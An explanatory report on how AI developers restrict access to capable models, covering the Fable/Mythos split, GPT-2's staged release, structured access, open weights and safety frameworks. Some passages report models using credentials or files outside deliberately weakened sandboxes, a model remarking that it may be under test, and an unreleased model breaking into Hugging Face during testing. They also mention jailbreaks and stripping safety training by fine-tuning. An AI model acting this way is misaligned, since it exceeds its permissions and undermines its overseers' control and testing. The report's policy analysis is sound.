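# Restricting access to advanced AI agents to prevent misuse: who decides and on what basis

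## What it means to restrict access, and who is able to do it

On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released one AI model as two products at the same price. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The products differ in their safeguards. When a Fable 5 user asks for help with hacking, or with most of biology and chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic feared that people would otherwise use the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws to cause serious harm, but it lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for the selected organisations. It kept the split in later versions. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described two products built on one model, with Fable available to all users and Mythos to organisations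 that apply.

Restricting access to a model means deciding, once the model exists, who may use it, for which tasks and on what terms. General availability means release to anyone who accepts the terms and pays. Withholding means that a developer chooses not to make a finished model generally available. Limiting what a model can do in the first place is a separate decision, and it affects every customer, however well vetted. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, criticize the usual debate over "open" and "closed" AI for conflating the two decisions. Anthropic made both in November 2026. Besides splitting Fable from Mythos, it deliberately held back, during training, some research abilities that could directly speed up AI development, keeping them at about the level of its model Opus 5.5, according to the Japanese news report *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表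 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (Mynavi News, 2026).

Restricting access is difficult because many dangerous abilities are dual use, meaning that the same skill can protect or harm depending on who has it. For example, Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a simple virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models without being trained for the task. This skill is useful to gene-therapy laboratories, but it might also help someone designing a dangerous virus. How much a release matters also depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. A model that is good at hacking adds little risk if publicly available models are just as good.

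### Agents and chatbots

An agentic system, or agent, is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that carries out many steps towards a goal without anyone approving each one. A chatbot only returns text, and a person has to carry out any steps that follow. Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model spent over a week on genomics research with only high-level human input. It assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a separate machine-learning model to recognise cells that play the same role in distantly related animals.

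Toh and Jain propose a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4. A level 0 system only responds to prompts. At level 1 it uses tools within a single exchange, with a person confirming, and at level 2 it carries out plans of several steps with human checkpoints. A level 3 system works for long periods with delegated authority over actions in the outside world. A level 4 system can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. Toh and Jain would restrict systems at the top two levels more tightly than they would on test scores alone, because they argue that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single misuse. Their scale is a proposal in a preprint, and no regulator applies it. The levels describe the whole system rather than the model inside it, so a customer who connects a chatbot's model to a command line has built an agent, often without the developer's involvement.

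Whoever decides on access has more to block when a model can carry out several parts of a cyberattack, from scouting the target to moving between machines inside a network. Anthropic calls this "agentic hacking." To guard against it, Anthropic designed Fable 5's safeguards to cover offensive cyber work in general as well as writing exploits, the pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw.

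### From internal use to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from closed to open: fully closed; gradual or staged release; access through a page that the developer hosts; access through a cloud service or API (an interface through which other programs send requests to the model); downloadable; and fully open. The paper treats whether to admit everyone or only chosen users as a separate choice, which a developer can make at several of these levels. By 2026 that choice had become the important one for the most capable agents, since the same API can serve the public, verified applicants and invited partners, with different functions blocked for each. The range below therefore sorts the options by who gets in and what they may do.

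A developer that keeps an agent for internal use only sees every use, can stop any of it, and has nothing outside the company to recall. But only the developer can study a fully closed system, as Solaiman points out, and the public may not know that it exists. The developer can also still use the system to speed up its own work. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi discusses an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that AI research inside Anthropic was running about 1.9 times as fast because of AI. The estimate concerned an internal model, not the one that Anthropic had just released.

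**Selected partners.** The developer chooses who gets access. Anthropic gave an earlier preview of Mythos to about 150 organisations, by TechSpot's count, through Project Glasswing. With so few customers, the developer knows each one and can cut off any of them. Solaiman warns that it cannot fully see whether users share their screens or passwords. She still considers restricted access a useful barrier, but one that leaves critical decisions, and therefore power, with the developer.

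**Verified users.** Under trusted access, users apply instead of being invited. The developer checks who the applicant is and what the access is for, then unlocks functions that it blocks for others. Anthropic runs one such programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. The developer can still monitor use and revoke access, but it now has to judge strangers, and its decisions are only as good as the evidence they supply. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. These customers do not go through the identity check, but the product limits what they can do with the model.

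**General availability with blocked functions.** Fable is released this way. The developer knows little about most users, so it relies on checking what they ask. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, block those that look dangerous. The developer can make them stricter or looser at any time. In early testing of version 5.2, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with version 5.1 and claimed that the protection was equally strong. The weak point is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, and aims to make serious jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch in time.

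**General availability.** Some models sold to the public have no safeguards that block requests in a given field. Anthropic notes, for example, that its older Claude Opus 4.6 has none that block cyber requests. The developer can still monitor traffic, close accounts, add classifiers later or withdraw the model, but it cannot take back answers the model has already given. This matters most with distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first one's outputs. The new model gains part of the first one's ability, and the developer does not control it.

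How much a developer sees at any of these stages depends as much on its contracts as on its engineering. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that passes through other companies' platforms, because some attacks only become visible across many requests. Many businesses do not want a supplier to hold their data. Mynavi News reported that by November Anthropic was working with a limited group of customers to test a system that runs the automated safety monitoring on data in the customer's own infrastructure, so that Anthropic retains none of it.

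**Open weights.** An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download. Toh and Jain write that the developer can no longer monitor how each copy is used, limit its rate of use, revoke access, update its safeguards, investigate abuse or retire it. People who download the model can also remove the safeguards trained into it. Toh and Jain cite Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. A test of the original model before release is therefore weak evidence about the versions that others make from it.

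The cost of hardware still limits who can use an openly released model, though unevenly. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that people confuse release with access, even though a model that anyone may download is of no use to someone who cannot run it. They estimate that the graphics processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the strongest open models, cost at least $200,000, and those for the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 cost $256,000. That expense stops a student but would hardly stop a state or a well-funded criminal group, and anyone can rent the hardware instead of buying it. Developers also publish smaller models distilled from the large ones, and some of these smaller models run on a personal computer.

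Toh and Jain acknowledge that open weights let people use models privately on their own machines, allow independent audits, and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. They object only to releasing the weights of the most capable systems, because release is the only step in widening access that cannot be reversed. A developer can start with restricted access and widen it gradually, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. This works only if the weights stay secret until their planned release. Stability AI began in 2022 by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion, planning to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

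### Who holds the levers

The developer's executives have the first say over access, since they approve a launch, choose its form and can end it. A board can overrule or replace the executives, so it can check a release if its members are willing to use that power. When Solaiman wrote in 2023, no outside standard bound either of them, and she found no body that could say what a responsible release was. Developers have since published their own rules, in which they promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. Who decides whether a model has reached a threshold is still contentious. thezvi reads the report that accompanied version 5.2 as showing that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then simply judges. He thinks the judgement is good most of the time, agrees with it on biological weapons and disputes it on the model's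 autonomy.

Cloud companies that resell a model, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft, can offer it on their platforms or remove it. This gives them less control than it seems to, because the developer may still decide which users to approve. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced Mythos 5.2 for American government security teams on a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate and that meets US arms-export rules. Although Amazon runs the machines, the teams apply for access through Anthropic's own verification programme.

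Governments can forbid access that a company would otherwise allow. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government placed both models under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, whether in the United States or abroad. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order therefore also cut off users it did not cover, because a developer can apply such a restriction only as precisely as it can identify its users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

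Toh and Jain want another party, either national AI safety institutes or a similar independent body, to certify which tier a system belongs to and on what conditions people may use it. They argue that developers can grade their own models quickly but nobody verifies the results, while legal thresholds have authority but are slow and coarse. The certifying body would also need to say in advance which test result counts as too high, a difficulty that thezvi raises about Anthropic.

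### Misuse and unauthorised action

Misuse is when a person directs a system to do harm, such as breaking into a company's network. Unauthorised action is when the system exceeds its instructions, such as when someone asks it to repair a program and it uses a password it was never given. This report covers misuse, and discusses unauthorised action only where it led to a decision about access.

Anthropic measures the second danger separately. For Mythos 5.2, it ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, which it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could not be solved inside the sandbox. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The fall is large, but the scenarios were designed to provoke this behaviour, so the figures do not show how often it occurs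 in ordinary work. Mythos 5.2 also produced remarks about possibly being in a test more often than earlier models did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

Checking customers does little to prevent misaligned behaviour by the model itself. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to be about as prone to such behaviour as Mythos 5 because they are the same model, and a hospital that passes every check can still have an agent that misbehaves. Anthropic's assessment of misaligned behaviour counts cooperation with a user's misuse as well as deception on the model's own account, so a model that refuses a criminal's request scores better on both misuse and misalignment. By contrast, keeping a model inside the company shuts out criminals, but the model could still take unauthorised actions when staff run it.

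## 2019 to 2024: the first withheld models and the argument over openness

Developers withheld language models over fears of misuse years before such models could operate a computer. The best-known early case is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 and at first declined to publish in full. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening passage, it could continue coherently for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, and the mass production of abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI therefore released only a small version, about 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review, with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the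 full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

OpenAI based the decision on little evidence. Nobody outside the company had used the model yet, so there was no misuse to examine. OpenAI had sample texts and a copy of the model trained further on Amazon reviews, which could write reviews with a chosen star rating. A good sample usually took a few attempts. Even on subjects common on the web, such as Brexit, only about half the attempts were reasonable.

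OpenAI had no threshold to apply either. It cited its Charter from the previous year, where it had predicted that safety concerns would reduce what it published, but the passage gives no level of ability at which that should happen. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was unsure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit who did so first and to give the field time to discuss what to do.

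Opinion split at once, and the online magazine The Gradient ran both *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. Some critics pointed out that Photoshop had long made fakery possible. The second article defended OpenAI on the grounds that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. A fast.ai post, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), made the case for release without claiming to settle the question. It endorsed OpenAI's call to involve more kinds of expert, since judging misuse requires knowing how earlier technologies fared.

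### GPT-2 comes out in stages

In May 2019 OpenAI published a larger version and began to describe its approach as "staged release", meaning that it would publish increasingly large models, with time to study each before the next. The scores below come from a survey in which Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found the models' texts.

| Release | Parameters | Credibility score (out of 10) |
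|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | not reported |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI said it made the May release partly because many others could already train a system of that quality. It also weighed how much work a person still had to do to get usable text, the demand for harmless uses, and what signs of misuse it could find. It published about 250,000 sample texts from each model so others could work on telling them from human writing.

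OpenAI gave four institutions, including Cornell, early access to the larger models. The University of Texas at Austin studied detection, the University of Oregon studied bias, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied extremist uses. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen which of GPT-2's articles the readers saw, so the 72% figure applies to a human propagandist working with GPT-2, not to GPT-2 alone.

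Existing methods for detecting machine-written text had accuracy rates in the low to mid-90s per cent, but OpenAI thought a working filter would need at least 99.9%. A filter that errs on one honest post in twenty would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million honest posts. Middlebury's researchers later showed that they could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

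By August OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, which hosts and distributes models, decided not to release the large version, and the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the largest versions of Grover, a similar model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues instead published a 1.5-billion-parameter replica built at Brown University, arguing in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's delay only worked if the model was hard to reproduce. They used open-source components and information that OpenAI had published, according to AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI failures, so a criminal with enough skill and computing power could have done the same.

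Another developer built a replica and kept it private, reasoning in *Addendum* that even an imperfect copy could save someone much of the computing needed to build a better one.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019 (Synced, 2019). Other developers had already published larger models, but OpenAI finished its schedule to provide a complete test of staged release. It had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases.

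That finding could mean that the danger was never serious or that the delay gave people time to prepare. Nobody can test what an immediate release in 2019 would have done, but from August the public had a model that readers found nearly as credible as the full one, and before November it also had the Brown replica. No visible wave of misuse followed, so the last months of withholding probably prevented little. The earlier months are harder to judge. OpenAI could not see what people did with downloaded copies, and anyone running a successful disinformation campaign has good reason to hide the tools.

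The delay did little harm, since researchers could use the smaller versions throughout, and it produced measurements that OpenAI did not have in February. But it could not have lasted, because withholding a model restricts access only until others can afford to build an equivalent. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, trained a model to GPT-2's level for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019.

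OpenAI itself also chose who got early access to the full model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board", because outside testers might seem to hold back criticism if the developer could end their access for publishing something unflattering.

### GPT-3 and structured access

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, entirely private. From June 2020 it ran the model on its own servers and let approved applicants use it through an API. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021. The company gave commercial reasons as well as safety ones. It said the API would earn money for research, and that few customers could run such a large model, with 175 billion parameters, themselves. This mix of reasons makes it hard to say how much of the restriction was precaution.

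The researcher Toby Shevlane named this arrangement "structured access" and argued for it as a general approach. As Toh and Jain summarize it, the developer provides a model's abilities through a controlled interface in order to enforce rules on use, monitor users and revoke access.

With structured access, a developer can start with less evidence about misuse because it can correct more of its mistakes later. A company that hosts its model can search its own records, cut off one abuser without affecting anyone else, and tighten a rule that proves too loose. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI had to guess at misuse before each release and then look for signs of it in public.

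A provider that offers a model through an interface still has to recognise misuse, which is hard when the skill is dual use. Some users can also alter the model, because some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, meaning train it further on their own data. Toh and Jain cite Zhan and colleagues, who used such a service to remove the protections from a closed model. Unlike with open weights, the provider can detect the attempt and end it.

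Meta tried something in between in early 2023, when it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied. By March the weights were circulating on file-sharing networks. Meta had vetted its users, but because the model no longer ran on Meta's computers, the company could not stop them from passing the files on.

### The argument over open weights

Many defenders of open weights object to the control at the center of Shevlane's argument. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) begins its account of the benefits of openness with power. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build applications.) The developer of a closed model alone decides, for every user, what the model may say or do. With open weights, a hospital, a newspaper or a speaker of a small language can adapt the model to different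 standards. Both sides accept that the same freedom lets a criminal train the safeguards away, but they disagree about how much this matters.

Another benefit of open weights is that outsiders can look inside a model, test it without the developer's permission and publish what they find. Some research is impossible without the weights. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated how people behave online, including their toxic speech, which most closed models would have refused to produce. Closed developers also retire old models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that used them. But weights do not show what data went into training, which researchers need to know to trace a bias to its source or check whether the data included the test questions.

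Elizabeth Seger and colleagues answered part of this case in 2023. By Toh and Jain's account, they opposed unrestricted release only for the most capable models, and proposed staged release and gated access as ways to keep many of the benefits. Auditors need deep access to a model, but that doesn't mean everyone does. Gated access answers the argument about scrutiny if someone other than the developer picks the auditors. It is a much weaker answer to the argument about power, because whoever runs it still decides who can use the model.

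Open weights plausibly bring economic benefits, but these have been poorly measured. Training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million graphics-processor hours, which Kapoor and colleagues price at about $6 million at early 2024 rates. A small company that downloads the weights avoids that expense. If customers build on many different models, one defect is also less likely to affect them all. But open weights don't make the chip market less concentrated, and developers of open models usually lack the records of user behaviour that closed developers use to improve theirs. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) could only infer the benefits from studies of related fields, such as an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. That estimate covers software in general, so it is weak evidence about the most capable AI models.

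Özcan and colleagues stress, as an argument against release, that it cannot be reversed. They add that a licence is a poor substitute for control. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for an innocent purpose. And one developer's caution achieves little if another publishes a comparable model. This was a real possibility, since a 2024 estimate put open models 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones.

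The two sides also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues accept that widespread catastrophic misuse had not occurred, but think that waiting for clear evidence of harm before acting could be a serious mistake. Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven studies of misuse and found that six, including Seger's discussion of cyberattacks, had not shown that open models added to existing risks. They add that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. The US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, took a middle position in 2024. It found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and act later.

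If a mistake is irreversible, there is good reason to demand more evidence before release. But no one could prove that a release is harmless, and requiring that proof would stop the research and competition that openness supports. A usable standard therefore has to specify what evidence would be enough to justify release.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues propose such a standard, a six-step method for estimating the marginal risk of open weights. They try it on automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to search other software for flaws.

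1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst states what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out and who that someone is, since a lone hacker and a state have very different resources. In the example, individual hackers, small groups or states use an open-weight model to find flaws that they can exploit.

2. **Estimate the existing risk without open models.** Attackers already had fuzzers, programs that feed unexpected input to software until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing ways into a system. They also had a standing advantage, because an attacker needs one usable flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them.

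3. **Describe the existing defences.** Organisations layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything. They run flaw-finding tools on their own systems, and some pay outsiders to report what they find.

4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for it, but it was unclear whether these relied on open models. The analyst should also ask how well a closed model would have prevented the misuse. Here the provider could watch requests, but it would struggle to tell attackers from defenders.

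5. **Ask how easily defenders could adapt.** Language models had already helped OSS-Fuzz, a widely used fuzzer, to test more code, and Google used them to explain what malicious files do. Defenders can also analyse signals from their own systems, which attackers cannot see as well.

6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The result holds only if defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. It also assumes that the balance between attack and defence does not change dramatically as models improve.

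On this basis, Kapoor and colleagues judged in February 2024 that the marginal risk was low. But they found considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people, because open image models, some of which run on a phone, let people without expertise make them.

The cyber result depended heavily on the fourth and sixth steps. An absence of known cases is the same kind of evidence OpenAI had in November 2019, and the next model can make it out of date. The assumption about a stable balance was the fragile one, as Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its cyber skills.

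Even a complete analysis using Kapoor and colleagues' framework would not settle whether to release a model. They acknowledge that the framework has no method for weighing benefits against risks, does not account for what society loses when a developer withholds a model, and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### When small increments add up

Comparing each release only with the last can also hide risk that builds up over a series of releases. Suppose each new model lets 10% more people carry out some attack than the model before it. An analyst who makes this comparison will find a small marginal risk every time and approve every release. After ten releases, about 2.6 times as many people can carry out the attack.

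OpenAI reasoned this way about GPT-2. It was more inclined to publish the full model because readers found its texts only 0.19 points more credible than those of the 774-million-parameter version. Compared with the model it had published in May, the gain was 0.84 points. This larger gain was probably harmless too, but the same argument would have applied to a dangerous ability.

The framework's second and third steps describe a world without any open models, so an analyst who takes them literally cannot use last month's open release to justify this month's. But the fourth step is looser, since it starts from the status quo and allows other baselines. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises an earlier policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues that recommended comparing open models with closed models or with older technologies. Because closed models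 improve every year, an open model that only catches up with them may seem to add little, even if it is far more capable than anything people could download before.

Comparing a release with what is already available is still the right way to find out what one decision will change. But a small increase in danger does not show that the total danger is acceptable. The total has to be judged separately, against a limit that stays the same when someone publishes a new model. No single developer causes the total danger, so none has much reason to measure it, and a government or an independent body is better placed to do so.

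A fixed starting point can also mislead, because defences improve too. A comparison with 2019 that left out better spam filters would overstate the danger of machine-written spam. The sensible measure compares the total ability now available to attackers with the defences people actually have in place.

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, even if later developers withhold theirs. A limit on open release therefore also has to take effect early, below the level of capability that would cause serious harm, with enough margin for abilities that users can add by training the model further.

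## 2023 to early 2026: developers write down when and how they will restrict

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it had no rule about which abilities were too dangerous to release. Anthropic published such a rule in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three are safety frameworks, published policies in which a developer sets out capability thresholds, the safeguards for each, and who approves a release. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had one.

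### From a test result to an access decision

A framework starts with a threat model, an account of who might misuse an AI system and how. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic tests for this ability, for instance by comparing how well people plan with and without the model.

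If the model has reached the threshold, Anthropic applies its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers, with exemptions for trusted users; payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks; and measures against theft of the model's weights. Executives then sign off on the release.

Developers therefore seldom withhold a model because of a worrying test result. More often they release it to the public with some functions blocked and give a few customers fuller access. Anthropic's policy has allowed for this difference since October 2024. It required a model for general access to withstand intensive red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards. For staff and sufficiently trusted users, it required access controls and monitoring instead. Anthropic also planned that month to vet partners on their trustworthiness and on how beneficial their intended use was (Anthropic, 2026).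 The policy thus provided for trusted access about a year and a half before Anthropic offered Mythos to selected organisations.

Anthropic at first tried to determine almost mechanically whether a model had reached a threshold. The 2023 version of its policy relied on tests specified in advance and on a safety buffer, which required a model to be far enough below the threshold to leave room for six times more scaling. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that the tests in one field were not designed to establish the buffer. It judged that these lapses had posed little risk. But it dropped the buffer because the science of testing was too immature to support precise predictions, and it replaced the prespecified tests with a requirement to make an affirmative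 case that the model was far enough from the threshold.

That change left more for Anthropic's staff to judge. It also put the burden of proof on the developer, which must now add safeguards if it cannot show that a model is safely below the threshold. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic no longer lists the controls that future models will need. It asks instead for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, and concedes that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good one.

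The policy contains one defence against small increases in risk adding up. Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic suggests judging this against a world where people have only the best AI models of 2023. Under that comparison, a new model can't look harmless just because Anthropic or a rival has already released a slightly weaker one.

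### Who decides at each company

Anthropic's misuse thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons but not hacking. A separate threshold covers models that could automate the work of large research teams. This threshold is relevant to every kind of misuse, because Anthropic recommends that developers of such models show that even state-backed users could not cause a catastrophe with them. The lack of a hacking threshold mattered in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a decision it says its policy did not require.

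At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report covering all the models publicly available at the time, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

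Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, approves releases under it and decides how to interpret it. The board has to approve any change to the policy. Staff can report suspected breaches to another executive, or to a board member if the complaint concerns the officer, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures. But nobody outside management has to approve an ordinary release.

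Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It can launch a model between reports, but must publish a separate analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. It may redact the public version of a report if it discloses each redaction, and at least 200 employees see the full text. An outside review of the contents is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions.

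The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves the final decision for OpenAI's leadership. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them. OpenAI publishes its test results with major releases.

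The second version of OpenAI's framework also stopped tracking persuasion. According to Fortune (2025), the company would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitor released models for violations. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi disputed this, citing the first version's Critical level, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their interests. He agreed that society has to respond to many forms of persuasion, but did not accept that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

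Another critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the second version for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that OpenAI does not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If OpenAI must make its safeguards "sufficient" but does not define the word, outsiders cannot tell in advance whether a dangerous model will go to everyone or only to vetted users.

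Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its framework has misuse levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation. The last of these is close to the category that OpenAI dropped. The company also sets lower alert thresholds so that it has time to respond before a model reaches a critical level. Once a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards keep the risk acceptable. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before the company makes the model generally available. Google DeepMind names several councils that can take part in such reviews, all inside Google. It also aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, a weaker commitment than Anthropic's schedule of public reports.

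OpenAI considers its framework out of date. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite in August 2026. Most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems that OpenAI was building. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Any framework that matches safeguards to estimated ability can fail this way, since a low estimate also removes the monitoring that might have exposed the mistake.

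OpenAI had apparently not published the new version by the end of November. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, set out early guidelines for safety documents that developers should have to produce before continuing a training run, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include no revised framework.

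OpenAI had meanwhile changed its practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release to customers. OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" take part in these decisions, but does not explain when they must.

### Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out

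Developers often cannot tell from tests whether a model has crossed a threshold. They can then use precautionary classification, applying the safeguards for a dangerous ability without concluding that the model has it. The case for this is that leaving out a necessary classifier could let somebody use the model to help build a weapon, which is worse than frustrating some legitimate users until the developer removes an unnecessary one.

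Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one of its trials, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Drafting a better plan is much easier than building a working weapon, and Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed its threshold. But it could not rule this out, although it had done so for every earlier model. It released Opus 4 to the public with ASL-3 protections, including classifiers aimed at a narrow range of questions about weapons.

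In July 2025 OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web, runs code and completes tasks for its user. OpenAI treated it as High for biological and chemical weapons, the level for systems that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. Subscribers could use the agent, but with extra safeguards on biology.

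OpenAI extended the practice to cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming agent. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck for attackers, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, and again acted because it could not rule this out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this as the company's first launch at the High cyber level and reports stronger cyber safeguards with each launch since.

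The decision on Opus 4 had the clearest support of the three, because Anthropic had found that people who used the model did much better than people who did not. OpenAI's two decisions were harder to check, because whether a developer can rule out an ability depends on the quality of its tests as well as on the model. A company with poor tests could therefore justify restricting almost anything. A precautionary label is also hard for critics to refute, because the developer has not claimed that the model is dangerous. Developers would be easier to hold to account if they stated, with the label, what evidence would lead them to remove it.

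Precaution can also prove justified. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. Less than a month later, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

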